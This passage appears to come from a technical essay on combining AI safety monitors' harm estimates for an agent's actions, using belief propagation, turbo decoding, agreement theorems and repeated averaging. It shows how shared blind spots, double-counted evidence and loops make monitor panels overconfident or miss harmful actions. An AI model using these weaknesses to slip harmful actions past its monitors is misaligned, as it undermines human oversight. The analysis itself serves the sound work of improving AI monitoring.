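The words "except c" in the formula for q make the message extrinsic. When A and B are two checks on one variable, the variable sends a ratio of 3 to A's check and 4 to B's check, and the final estimate has odds of 12. The formula for r has the same safeguard, because a check's message to x leaves out the message x sent to it.

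### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose an agent has taken two actions, and the monitors put the probability of harm at 0.2 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2. Before any further evidence, whether one action was harmful is independent of whether the other was. A customer table then turns out to be missing, which means at least one action was harmful. The check for the missing table is 0 if both actions were harmless and 1 otherwise.

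Each variable sends the check its monitor's estimate. Written as (harmful, harmless), the messages are (0.2, 0.8) for action 1 and (0.3, 0.7) for action 2.

The check next computes its message to action 1. If action 1 was harmful, action 2 could have been harmful or harmless, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. If action 1 was harmless, action 2 must have been harmful, so the sum is 0.3. The message to action 1 is therefore (1, 0.3). By the same reasoning, the message to action 2 is (1, 0.2).

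Multiplying these by the monitors' estimates gives:

Action 1: (0.2 × 1, 0.8 × 0.3) = (0.20, 0.24), so the probability of harm is 0.20 / 0.44 = 45.5%

Action 2: (0.3 × 1, 0.7 × 0.2) = (0.30, 0.14), so the probability of harm is 0.30 / 0.44 = 68.2%

Listing every combination confirms both figures. Both actions were harmful with probability 0.06, only action 1 with probability 0.14, only action 2 with probability 0.24, and neither with probability 0.56. The missing table rules out "neither", and the other probabilities add up to 0.44. The probability that action 1 was harmful is therefore (0.06 + 0.14) / 0.44, or about 45%, and the probability that action 2 was harmful is (0.06 + 0.24) / 0.44, or about 68%. The two estimates add up to more than 100% because both actions may have been harmful.

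An echo can also lower suspicion. If the variables sent their revised estimates of 45.5% and 68.2% back to the check as fresh evidence, the estimate for action 1 would fall to 26.8% and that for action 2 to 48.5%, because suspicion of each action would count as a reason to excuse the other. These estimates add up to only about 75%, but they must add up to at least 100% if at least one of the actions was harmful.

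Now add a third action, with a 0.1 probability of harm, and a missing backup, which establishes that action 2 or action 3 was harmful. The check for the backup sends (1, 0.1) to action 2. Action 2 multiplies this by its monitor's estimate and sends (0.3, 0.07) to the check for the customer table, and that check sends (0.37, 0.3) to action 1. Working out the remaining messages in the same way gives the last column of this table:

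| Action | Monitor's estimate | After the missing table | After the missing backup as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45.5% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 14.0% |

The missing backup makes action 2 the most likely cause of both losses, so suspicion of action 1 drops by almost half. Whoever calculates the estimate for action 1 needs no other information about action 3 or the backup, because the pair (0.37, 0.3) contains everything relevant about them.

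Pearl's 1982 algorithm covered trees in which each effect has a single direct cause. In *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, Kim and Pearl extended the method to effects with several possible causes. The extended method applies, for example, when either of two actions could explain a missing table.

### Why the result is exact when there are no loops

The three-action graph has no loops, so there is only one route between any two nodes, and cutting any link would split the graph in two. Each of the two messages along that link summarises all the evidence on the side it comes from. Every report and every check therefore reaches a given variable once.

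In algebra, this is the rule that ab + ac equals a(b + c). MIT's *Tutorial on Factor Graph and Belief Propagation* gives an example with five variables and five checks:

g = fA(x₁) fB(x₂) fC(x₁, x₂, x₃) fD(x₃, x₄) fE(x₃, x₅)

To get an estimate for x₁, we need the total of g over all values of the other four variables. If each is a yes-or-no variable, that means 16 combinations for each value of x₁. But x₄ appears only in fD and x₅ only in fE, so we can add those up separately:

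total = fA(x₁) Σ fB(x₂) fC(x₁, x₂, x₃) [Σ fD(x₃, x₄)] [Σ fE(x₃, x₅)]

The inner sums run over x₄ and x₅, and the outer sum runs over x₂ and x₃. Each bracket depends only on x₃, so the message from fD or fE to x₃ is a short list of numbers, one for each value of x₃. Belief propagation gets the same result as the full calculation, but orders the sums so that it takes fewer steps. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables, since 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations.

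*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) illustrates the flow of messages with tokens on a tree. A new observation places a token on its link. A processor that absorbs a token sends new ones along every link except the one the token arrived on. In Pearl's example with two new observations, all the tokens have disappeared after six steps and every estimate is correct. The paper shows that the time needed is proportional to the longest path in the network.

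Loops remove this guarantee, because evidence can leave a monitor by one link and return by another. University of Guelph's *What if agents are not organized into a MSBN?*, a slide about networks of cooperating agents, describes an agent that receives a message without knowing that it rests on the agent's own earlier evidence, and so counts that evidence twice. This is harmless if the agents exchange only certainties, since learning a proven fact twice changes nothing, but it produces false beliefs when their knowledge is uncertain.

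Even without loops, belief propagation is exact only for the graph and numbers that the designer supplied. In the earlier case where the same harmless features set off both A and B, an accurate graph needs a second variable for those features, linked to both reports. This creates a loop from the harm variable through A's report to the shared cause and back through B's report. If the designer leaves out the shared cause, the graph has no loops, but belief propagation returns 92.3% instead of the correct 82.8%. A designer who knows about one such cause can remove the loop by merging it with the harm variable into a single variable with four values. With 20 yes-or-no causes, the merged variable would have about two million values.

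### Turbo decoding

The most successful exchange of extrinsic messages comes from telecommunications. A transmitter sends a string of bits, noise disturbs them on the way, and a receiver has to estimate what they were. The transmitter helps by adding redundancy, most simply by sending every bit twice. Frey and MacKay, in *A Revolution*, point out that averaging the two received values halves the variance of the noise, as two independent monitors would. A more efficient method is to add parity bits. A parity bit makes the number of ones in a chosen group of bits even, so if noise flips one bit of the group, the count becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. In a factor graph, the bits are variables and each parity rule is a check.

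*Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* (Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, 1993) introduced turbo codes, which protect the same bits with two sets of redundancy. One encoder reads the bits in their original order and produces redundant bits, each depending on the current bit and some earlier ones. A second encoder does the same after an interleaver shuffles the bits in a fixed way. The transmitter sends the original bits and some of each encoder's output.

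The receiver has one decoder for each set of redundant bits, and both decoders also use the received values of the original bits. For each original bit, they work with the log-odds that it is a 1. Suppose the transmitter sends +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, the receiver measures x, and the noise has variance σ². The measurement alone gives log-odds of 2x/σ². With a noise variance of 1, a measurement of 0.6 gives log-odds of 1.2, or a 77% probability that the bit is a 1.

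Decoding then goes as follows:

1. Decoder 1 combines the measurements of the original bits with the first set of redundancy and calculates the log-odds of every bit.
2. For each bit, it subtracts the log-odds that came from the bit's own measurement and any that came from decoder 2. In the first round, decoder 2 has not yet contributed anything.
3. The interleaver shuffles these extrinsic values into the order that decoder 2 uses.
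4. Decoder 2 takes the values as its prior log-odds, adds the evidence from the measurements and the second set of redundancy, and calculates new log-odds.
5. It subtracts the bit's own measurement and decoder 1's contribution, restores the original order and returns the result to decoder 1.
6. After a number of rounds, the receiver adds three quantities for each bit: the log-odds from its measurement and the latest extrinsic value from each decoder. If the sum is positive it reads the bit as 1, and if negative as 0.

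TU Berlin's *Turbo Codes and Iterative Decoding* gives an example in which a decoder has log-odds for one bit of 1.2 from the measurement and 0.8 from the other decoder, and calculates a new total of 3.5. It sends only the extrinsic message, which is 3.5 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 1.5. If it sent the full 3.5, its partner would add the measurement's 1.2 and its own 0.8 a second time and arrive at 5.5, or a probability of 99.6%, when the evidence supports 3.5, or 97.1%. Over many rounds, this feedback drives the log-odds up without limit and produces confident wrong decisions.

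A and B had nothing to add after one exchange, but the decoders gain from further rounds because they are estimating thousands of linked bits. When decoder 2 improves its estimate of one bit, decoder 1 can use it to improve the estimates of that bit's neighbours. The interleaver scatters those neighbours across decoder 2's sequence, where their improved estimates help with other bits. Each round can therefore bring in evidence from measurements that have not yet affected a given bit. Monitors that exchange numbers about a single claim, with no links to other claims, don't gain new evidence this way.

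The interleaver also delays the return of a decoder's own evidence to it. A decoder's extrinsic value for a bit depends mostly on nearby bits, so without shuffling, both decoders would use the same neighbours. Berrou and colleagues wrote 65,536 bits into a 256-by-256 grid row by row and read them out in a scrambled order. Bits that are neighbours for one decoder are then usually far apart for the other, so the messages are only weakly correlated with the evidence the recipient already has. This independence is approximate and weakens with more rounds, because evidence eventually returns to its source through chains of other bits.

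After 18 rounds of decoding, turbo codes needed only about 17% more power (0.7 decibels) than Shannon's limit, the weakest signal at which any code could work reliably. At that signal strength, the decoder got about one bit in 100,000 wrong, according to TU Berlin. Many information theorists at first refused to believe the result. Turbo codes later carried data in 4G mobile networks, but 5G replaced them with other codes, mainly because those were easier to decode at very high speeds.

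Berrou and colleagues had to shrink the extrinsic messages to get this performance, because the error rate could rise from one round to the next under some conditions. They divided each message by 1 + 0.15 × |Λ|, where Λ is the decoder's log-odds for that bit, so the reductions were largest where the decoder was most confident. At log-odds of 3.5, for example, this reduces a message by about a third.

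Further rounds also help only if the initial evidence is good enough. In an example from TU Berlin, with a signal of 0.5 decibels, the decoders stop improving when their messages carry 62% of the information needed to settle each bit. At 0.9 decibels, they keep improving until almost every bit is right. The method behind this prediction assumes a long block of bits. It can be too optimistic by a decibel or more for blocks shorter than about 1,000 bits, and an agent's log with a few dozen actions would be a very short block.

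### The link with Pearl's algorithm

Berrou and colleagues found the decoding procedure by experiment. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, showed that it was Pearl's method. They drew the network of dependencies in a turbo code, applied his equations in a particular order and got exactly the turbo decoder's messages. AI researchers had known the algorithm for years, but few information theorists had heard of it.

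The graph of a turbo code contains loops, because two bits that affect the first set of redundant bits also affect the second. Pearl's proof therefore does not apply, and McEliece and colleagues had no general explanation for the decoder's accuracy. TU Berlin attributes the accuracy largely to the interleaver, which shuffles the bits so that the graph behaves, around any one bit, as if it had no loops. McEliece and colleagues disagree, because their own graph has many short loops. They think the shuffling makes the code itself good, and that the decoder's accuracy needs a separate explanation.

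Some evidence for their view comes from Frey and MacKay, who decoded a tiny code with four information bits and several short loops. Five rounds of belief propagation performed almost as well as exact decoding. Frey and MacKay suggest that the method may work because, in a decoding problem, one message has nearly all the probability. If so, the success of turbo decoding is weaker support for exchange between monitors than it appears, because people most need a panel's help with logs that have several plausible explanations.

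### Redundancy and noise

Communications engineers design the redundancy in a message by choosing how many extra bits to send, how to shuffle the original bits and which of them each extra bit depends on. The resulting relations always hold in the transmitted message. A designer of AI monitors has to work with whatever relations exist between an agent's actions. A missing table may link two actions, but most actions have no such link, and a link may hold only with some probability. The designer can give the monitors different material, for example by having A read the commands while B compares the repository before and after. That resembles giving each decoder its own redundancy, but A and B may still make the same mistakes.

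The engineers also have a good model of the noise. Frey and MacKay assume that noise disturbs every transmitted bit independently and with the same variance, which the decoder needs to turn measurements into log-odds. If the decoder assumed half the true variance, it would double the log-odds from every measurement. Real channels can depart from the model, but engineers can test a decoder on messages they already know. Berrou and colleagues simulated about eight million bits to measure their lowest error rates. Anthropic, by contrast, had very few real dangerous actions with which to measure how often its monitor missed them, and the errors of the judges in Kohli's panel were far from independent.

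The two decoders share the measurements of the original bits. They can subtract this shared evidence because they know its exact contribution, which is 1.2 in TU Berlin's example. Two monitors that read the same log may share nearly all their evidence, and nobody knows how much of B's 75% rests on the same line that raised A's estimate. Dividing out A's message does not remove this overlap. Even a copy of A that estimated the harm before seeing A's report would return an extrinsic 4, and A would count the same evidence twice.

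## Does reaching agreement show that the evidence has been pooled?

When monitors exchange estimates until they all report the same number, that number may reflect everything they have observed or only part of it. Economists and computer scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for reasoners who apply Bayes' rule without error.

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves the basic result. Suppose two reasoners start with the same prior over the claim and everything either might observe. Each then makes a private observation and updates. If their new estimates are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both reasoners know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

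The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge, grouped by what A might have observed. A's estimate must be the same number, p, in every group, since otherwise B could not be sure that A's estimate was p. The probability of the claim across the whole set is therefore also p. Grouping the same situations by what B might have observed shows in the same way that this probability is B's estimate, q. Both calculations use the same prior and the same situations, so p equals q.

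These are strong assumptions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2015) examines four more assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning easier to audit, applying the theorem to debates between language models is a modelling assumption, because copies of one base model only approximate reasoners with a common prior. The theorem doesn't require the prior to be correct, so two reasoners who share a mistaken prior will also agree.

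### How ideal reasoners reach agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two reasoners can reach agreement. The reasoners take turns announcing their estimates, and each revises their own based on what they can infer from the other's. If the number of possible observations is finite, they reach a common estimate after a finite number of steps.

Suppose 20 of 80 past logs were harmful. Monitor A sorts logs into types 1, 2 and 3 by the commands they contain, and monitor B sorts them into types X, Y and Z by the state of the repository afterwards. Both have this table:

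| | B finds X | B finds Y | B finds Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds 1 | 9 harmful, 3 harmless | none | 24 harmless |
| A finds 2 | none | 3 harmful | 9 harmless |
| A finds 3 | 24 harmless | 8 harmful | none |

A new log arrives, and A finds type 1 while B finds type X. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. A reports 25%, because 9 of the 36 logs in its row were harmful. The other two rows also give 25%, so B learns nothing.
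2. B reports 25%, because 9 of the 36 logs in its column were harmful. Column Y would have given 100% and column Z 0%, so A can infer that B found X.
3. A now considers only the 12 logs that were both type 1 and type X. Nine of them were harmful, so A reports 75%.
4. B infers that A found type 1, because type 3 would have led A to report 0%. B reports 75% as well.

The final 75% is the right estimate given both observations, but the monitors had already agreed on 25% after two announcements. This is a simplified version of an example in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), where the reasoners announce 25% four times in a row before both move to 75%. Disagreement can be equally uninformative, because two ideal reasoners can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree.

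*Rational Dialogues* also proves that any finite series of announcements could come from two ideal reasoners with some prior, unless one reasoner announces 0% or 100% and the other doesn't immediately agree. Someone who sees two monitors report 25% therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the exchange has finished.

### Agreement that leaves evidence out

Monitors can reach even lasting agreement without pooling all their evidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete one of two databases, a test one or a live one. Monitor A reads only the user's request, and monitor B reads only the agent's command. The request is equally likely to name either database, and so is the command, independently of the request. The deletion is harmful if the command names a different database from the request.

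Whatever A reads, the chance of a mismatch is 50%, and the same is true for B. Both report 50%, so neither learns anything from the other's report, and further rounds change nothing. Yet if the monitors shared what they had read, they would know for certain whether the deletion was harmful. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses the abstract version of this example, in which each reasoner sees one fair bit and the claim is true when the bits differ.

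In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called such failures rare because they found that, for almost every prior, a single exchange gives the same result as sharing the observations directly. Different observations usually lead to slightly different estimates, so the recipient can infer the observation from the estimate. If A's estimate were 50.1% after one request and 49.9% after the other, B could work out which request A had read. But B would have to know the prior exactly, and A would have to send enough digits, since both estimates round to 50%.

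The problem can get worse with more agents. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which agents share a reward and tell each other only which action they think is best. In one of these games, three agents each receive a random digit. They have to give the last digit of two sums, the first agent's digit plus the second's and the second agent's digit plus the third's. All 100 possible answers are equally likely, even to an agent that knows its own digit. A tiny bonus for "0, 0" makes that everyone's best guess, so they agree on it immediately and never change their answer. They are right 1% of the time, but would be right every time if they shared their digits.

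Another of their games shows how long a temporary agreement can last. Two agents receive numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or one apart, and they have to decide which. The probabilities are set so that an agent holding 50 thinks "different" is more likely, because its partner could hold 49 or 51. Only an agent at either end of the range would answer "equal", because it has just one possible neighbour. Each round in which both answer "different" therefore rules out the two ends of the remaining range. If both agents hold 50, they agree on the wrong answer 49 times before switching to "equal". They could have settled the question at once by telling each other whether their numbers were odd or even.

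### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues identify a condition under which ideal reasoners who agree must also be close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. Their observations have to be informational substitutes, meaning that an observation is worth less to someone who already has the other one. The value of an observation is the amount by which it reduces the expected squared error of the estimate:

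value of A's observation when B's is known ≤ value of A's observation alone

Monitors A and B from the branch-deletion example meet this condition. With even prior odds, an estimate of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. A's report reduces this by 0.09, to 0.16. If B's report is already known, the expected error is 0.208, and A's report reduces it by only 0.067, to 0.142. In the database example, the two observations are complements rather than substitutes, because A's observation does not reduce the expected error on its own but reduces it by 0.25 once B's is known.

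The inequality must also hold however we narrow what A and B might have observed, because each announcement narrows the possibilities. Frongillo and colleagues call this stricter condition "rectangle substitutes". Agreement also tends to last under this condition, because reasoners close to the fully informed estimate cannot later move far apart.

The guarantee is numerically weak. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, the average squared distance from the fully informed estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of 10 percentage points, the reasoners would have to agree to within about 0.006 points. This is a worst-case bound, so many pairs would do better. If the observations miss the substitutes condition by some amount, the bound grows by the same amount. The database example misses it by 0.25, which is the squared error of reporting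 50% when the answer is certain.

Giving each monitor on a panel a different part of the record may reduce shared errors, but it can also separate facts that matter only in combination, such as a request and the command that should have matched it. Monitors that read different parts may need to exchange the facts themselves, because their estimates can leave out important details.

### Protocols for imperfect predictors

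Real monitors don't have a complete and correct prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces ideal reasoning with a condition called conversation calibration, which can be tested on past cases. Two parties take turns sending a prediction, and after each case they learn the true answer. A is conversation-calibrated if, among the cases where B has just reported about 30% and A replies with 60%, 60% turn out to be harmful, and if A's predictions match the actual rate of harm in the same way for every other pair of numbers and in every round.

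Parties that meet this condition cannot keep disagreeing. In the cases just described, the average squared error is 0.33 for B's prediction of 30% and 0.24 for A's prediction of 60%. The difference is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the predictions. Every substantial disagreement therefore reduces the error of the next prediction, which cannot continue indefinitely because the error cannot fall below zero.

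After enough cases, the two parties agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of cases, in at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds. To agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases, they might need as many as 2,000 rounds. If they instead exchange only the action each thinks best, the limit is roughly 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values, where ε now measures how much worse each party thinks the other's choice is. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns any predictive model into a calibrated participant, but the number of labelled cases it needs grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for these values. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the cases, so ordinary data may require far less.

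The final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, but they may still be less accurate than the combined evidence would allow. Two monitors that always report 50% in the database example are perfectly calibrated.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about how accurate the parties' predictions are compared with those of a predictor that sees both parties' data. The parties still exchange only predictions, but each has to meet a stricter standard. Within each group of cases defined by the latest pair of predictions, no simple rule based on a party's own data can be more accurate than that party's prediction. The simple rules belong to a class chosen in advance, such as weighted sums of the data with limits on the weights.

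The result also requires a "weak learning" condition. If some rule using the combined data predicts better than a constant, some rule using only one party's data must also do so, even if only slightly. Over many cases, the average squared error of the final predictions then approaches or falls below that of the best combined rule. The length of the conversations has to grow with the number of cases, but more slowly.

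Weighted sums satisfy the weak-learning condition, so two parties can match the best weighted sum of all their data without sharing any of it. In the database example, though, the best weighted sum of the two bits always predicts 50%. A rule that checks whether the bits differ would predict perfectly, but allowing such rules violates the condition, because neither bit is useful alone.

*Collaborative Prediction* also shows why several rounds may be necessary. It constructs a case where the best predictor is a weighted sum, both for each party alone and for the two together, yet no formula for combining the parties' separate best predictions can match the best joint predictor. Combining their predictions only once would lose information that a longer exchange could recover.

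### Verdicts, probabilities and mazes

Exchanging verdicts instead of probabilities can also lose information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of clues. In one instance, A's first clue raises the probability of harm from 50% to 70%. B's clue, combined with that one, lowers it to 55%, and A's remaining clue, combined with both, lowers it to 45%. A and B reach 45% in three messages if they exchange probabilities. If they exchange only verdicts, A reports "harmful" and so does B, since 55% is above half. B would also have reported "harmful" if its clue had raised the probability, so A learns nothing and repeats "harmful". With the numbers in this example, the verdicts lead to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

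Shi and colleagues then tested language models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw half of the cells and exchanged messages over several rounds to choose each move. Stating probabilities worked no better than proposing a move for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct each stated probability, using that probability and the previous message. After four rounds, the corrections at least doubled every model's success rate.

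Some of this gain had little to do with pooling evidence. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained network for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. Even with corrections, the pairs did far worse than a single model that saw the whole maze, which GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the time. Correcting a probability cannot restore information that the agent never put into it. A maze also has a definite solution, which many of a monitor's judgements would lack.

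### Repeated averaging

A much simpler way to reach agreement is for each monitor to replace its estimate with a weighted average of its own and others' estimates, and to repeat this with the same weights. This model is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. If w(i, j) is the weight that monitor i gives to monitor j, and each monitor's weights add up to 1, then

new estimate of i = Σ w(i, j) × old estimate of j, over all j

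If every monitor gives some weight to itself and can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, the estimates converge. The final estimate is a weighted average of the original ones. A monitor's weight in it, or influence s(j), is the sum of the weights that others and itself give it, each multiplied by the influence of the monitor giving it:

s(j) = Σ s(i) × w(i, j), over all i, with the influences adding up to 1

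Suppose A, B and C from the branch-deletion example are arranged in a line with B in the middle. A and C each average their own estimate equally with B's, and B averages all three equally.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 64.7% | 58.3% |
| Limit | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

The influences are 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B has more influence only because of its position. If C were in the middle instead, the group would settle on 58.4%. Neither consensus is close to the 85.7% that Bayes' rule gave earlier for the same three reports, and an average can never fall outside the range of the group's estimates.

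B gains influence because its own estimate comes back to it. After the first round, A's 77.5% and C's 54% both include B's original 75%, but B averages them in as if they were entirely new evidence. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias", and shows that it makes a person's influence on a group depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Extrinsic messages are meant to prevent this repetition.

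A bias that all the monitors share survives any number of averaging rounds. Write each monitor's original estimate as θ + b + e(i), where θ is the right estimate, b is the shared bias and e(i) is the monitor's individual error. Because the influences add up to 1, the final estimate is

θ + b + Σ s(i) × e(i)

Averaging can cancel the individual errors, but the shared bias b remains in full. Suppose the right estimate for a group of logs is 50%. Three monitors all overestimate by 20 points, and two of them also err by 10 points in opposite directions, so they report 80%, 70% and 60%. If they exchange estimates in the line described above, with the 70% monitor in the middle, they converge on 70%. Averaging removes the original spread, which at least suggested some uncertainty, but leaves the 20-point bias. Checking the estimates against labelled logs would reveal the bias, because only about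 half of the logs rated 70% would be harmful.

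## Why does repeated exchange turn shared errors into false confidence?

Monitors that combine their estimates by multiplying odds become more certain of a shared bias, in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, a monitor's own evidence comes back to it through other monitors, and it counts that evidence again. Second, different monitors' evidence has a common cause that the designer's model omits, so the monitors count one mistake as several independent findings. Averaging the estimates also preserves a shared bias, but it does not make the monitors more certain of it.

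### Three monitors with one blind spot

Suppose three monitors all say "safe" on the same random 10% of items, whether or not the items are harmful. On the remaining items, each monitor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A new item has a 50% prior probability of being harmful, and all three monitors say "safe".

If the item is harmful, either it falls in the blind spot or all three monitors made separate mistakes. If it is harmless, either it falls in the blind spot or all three judged it correctly. The probabilities of three "safe" reports are therefore

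harmful: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.1009

harmless: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.7561

and the chance of harm is 0.1009 / (0.1009 + 0.7561) = 11.8%.

Tested alone, each monitor would label about 19% of harmful items and 91% of harmless ones "safe". Each "safe" label therefore has a likelihood ratio for harm of 0.19/0.91 = 0.209. If half the items are harmful, multiplying three of these ratios, as if the monitors erred independently, gives odds of harm of 0.0091, or a 0.9% chance. Out of 1,000 such items, the panel would unanimously pass about 50 harmful ones, while this calculation predicts three.

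Now suppose each monitor posts its total of 0.0091 for the others to read. If each then treats the three posted totals as new evidence and multiplies them together, the odds of harm fall to 0.0091³, or about 7.5 in ten million, even though no monitor has looked at the item again.

Extrinsic messages prevent this last step. Each monitor would send only its own 0.209, and the total would stay at 0.0091 however long the exchange lasted. But the estimate would still be 0.9%, about a thirteenth of the correct figure, because the overlap existed before the monitors exchanged anything.

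Adding monitors with the same blind spot makes the gap wider:

| Monitors, all saying "safe" | Correct chance of harm | Chance if multiplied as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 0.00002% |

The correct figure starts to rise after the second monitor. Outside the blind spot, ten monitors would all pass a harmless item only 35% of the time, because each sometimes raises a false alarm. If all ten pass an item, that is therefore a sign that it may lie in the blind spot, where their reports are worthless.

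Ignoring a shared cause of error can also reverse the verdict. Suppose a fourth monitor, which lacks the blind spot and is right 90% of the time, flags the item. Its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 9. The correct estimate rises from 11.8% to 54.6%, but the calculation that assumes independence gives only 7.6%, which overrules the only monitor able to detect the problem.

### Evidence that returns by another route

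The extrinsic rule stops evidence from going straight back to its sender, but not from returning through a third party. Suppose an agent has deleted three files, and any two of the deletions are probably both harmful or both harmless. A check on each pair assigns 0.9 if the two are alike and 0.1 if they differ. A monitor estimates an 80% chance that deletion 1 is harmful, and there is no evidence about the other two. The correct estimate for deletion 1 is still 80%, because the other deletions add no information about it.

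However, the three checks form a loop, so the 80% travels from deletion 1 to deletion 2, then to deletion 3 and back to deletion 1, and also in the opposite direction. Every message follows the extrinsic rule, which only requires deletion 3 to leave out what it received directly from deletion 1. The estimate for deletion 1 rises to 93.4% after one lap and 95.5% after two, and settles at 95.9%.

Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, derived the size of this error for graphs with a single loop. One lap multiplies a message by a fixed matrix. For yes-or-no variables the matrix has two eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches its two special directions. Let r be the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, and b the estimate on which belief propagation settles. For a variable in the loop,

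correct estimate = (b + r(1 − b)) / (1 + r)

In the example, r is 0.21, and correcting with it brings the estimate from 95.9% back to 80%. The same ratio determines how quickly the messages settle, because each lap's change is eventually about r times the previous one. A program can therefore measure r during the exchange and correct the estimate exactly.

The formula also shows that the estimate for a yes-or-no variable in the loop always ends up on the correct side of 50%. The estimate is overconfident when r is positive and underconfident when r is negative. If the three checks favoured unlike pairs instead, the returning message would contradict the original evidence, and the estimate for deletion 1 would settle at 61.8%.

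Variables outside the loop but linked to it have no such guarantee, because evidence from inside the loop reaches them several times while their own evidence counts once. Suppose a fourth deletion is linked only to deletion 1, by the same kind of check, and its own monitor puts it at 20%. The correct estimate is 41.6%, but belief propagation gives 51.5%. Weiss found an error of this kind in a simulated network of seven variables.

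### Why the most probable answer can survive

A variant of belief propagation called max-product looks for the most probable combination of harmful actions, rather than estimating how likely each action is to have been harmful. Where the ordinary version adds up the products for all values of the other variables, max-product keeps only the largest one. Weiss proved that if the graph has a single loop and max-product settles, it selects the most probable combination, regardless of the loop's length or how many values each variable can take.

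The proof unwraps the loop into a long chain in which the variables repeat in order (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on), each copy with the same evidence attached. The messages on the loop match those on the chain, which are exact because the chain has no loops. A combination repeated n times along the chain has its original probability raised to the nth power, apart from an effect at the two ends that becomes negligible as the chain grows. If one combination is 1.5 times as probable as another, counting everything three times makes it about 3.4 times as probable, which exaggerates the margin but leaves the same combination ahead.

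The probability of a single event is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it occurs, and counting all the evidence the same number of extra times can change which sum is larger. Suppose an action is harmful in one combination with probability 40%, and harmless in two others with probability 30% each. Counting all the evidence three times gives them weights of 0.064, 0.027 and 0.027. The most probable combination is unchanged, but the probability of harm rises from 40% to 54%, so harm becomes more likely than not. Weiss's formula rules out such a reversal for yes-or-no variables in a single loop, but not for variables with more than two values.

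Weiss simulated 5,000 random cases for each of two structures, a loop of three-valued variables and a loop with a tree attached. Max-product never settled on a wrong combination of values, while ordinary belief propagation sometimes did. In about 5% of the simulations, max-product cycled between answers instead of settling.

In a network with several loops, some evidence may return by more routes than other evidence. Weiss calls a network "balanced" if it unwraps into arbitrarily large trees that contain every variable and every link equally often, except at the edge. Evidence is then double counted equally, which leaves the best answer unchanged. But a tree can have so many branches that its edge grows as fast as its interior, and effects at the edge may decide the outcome. Weiss therefore has no proof that max-product is right on balanced networks, only a necessary condition, which is that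 the exchange should reach a correct answer from different starting messages.

The simulations on balanced networks are encouraging for max-product. In 10,000 random cases on a five-variable network, it never settled on a wrong answer, while ordinary belief propagation did so in 2.47% of cases. On a miniature three-bit turbo code, max-product had an error rate below 0.1%, compared with 16% for ordinary belief propagation.

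These figures exclude runs that never settled. Weiss and Freeman, in *On the optimality of solutions of the max-product belief propagation algorithm*, report that max-product settles less often than ordinary decoding on the miniature turbo code, and so does worse overall. They also prove a weaker guarantee that holds for any graph. Once max-product has settled, changing its answer on any set of variables that forms only trees and separate single loops makes the answer less probable. A better answer may still exist, but it would have to differ on a set of variables that includes connected loops.

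A panel of monitors that has to pick out the most suspicious set of actions may still get it right when repeated exchange has inflated its confidence. But a system that blocks any action rated above 95% would block deletion 1 when the evidence supports a rating of only 80%.

### What damping changes

When messages keep swinging between values, engineers often damp them by mixing each new message with the previous one:

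message sent = (1 − μ) × new message + μ × old message

Here μ is at least 0 and less than 1. Mixing makes each step smaller, so the exchange may settle where it would otherwise oscillate. It does not change the values at which the exchange can settle, because once the messages stop changing, the new message equals the old one and any mixture of the two is the same message. In the three-deletion example, damping would make the estimate climb more slowly to the same 95.9%.

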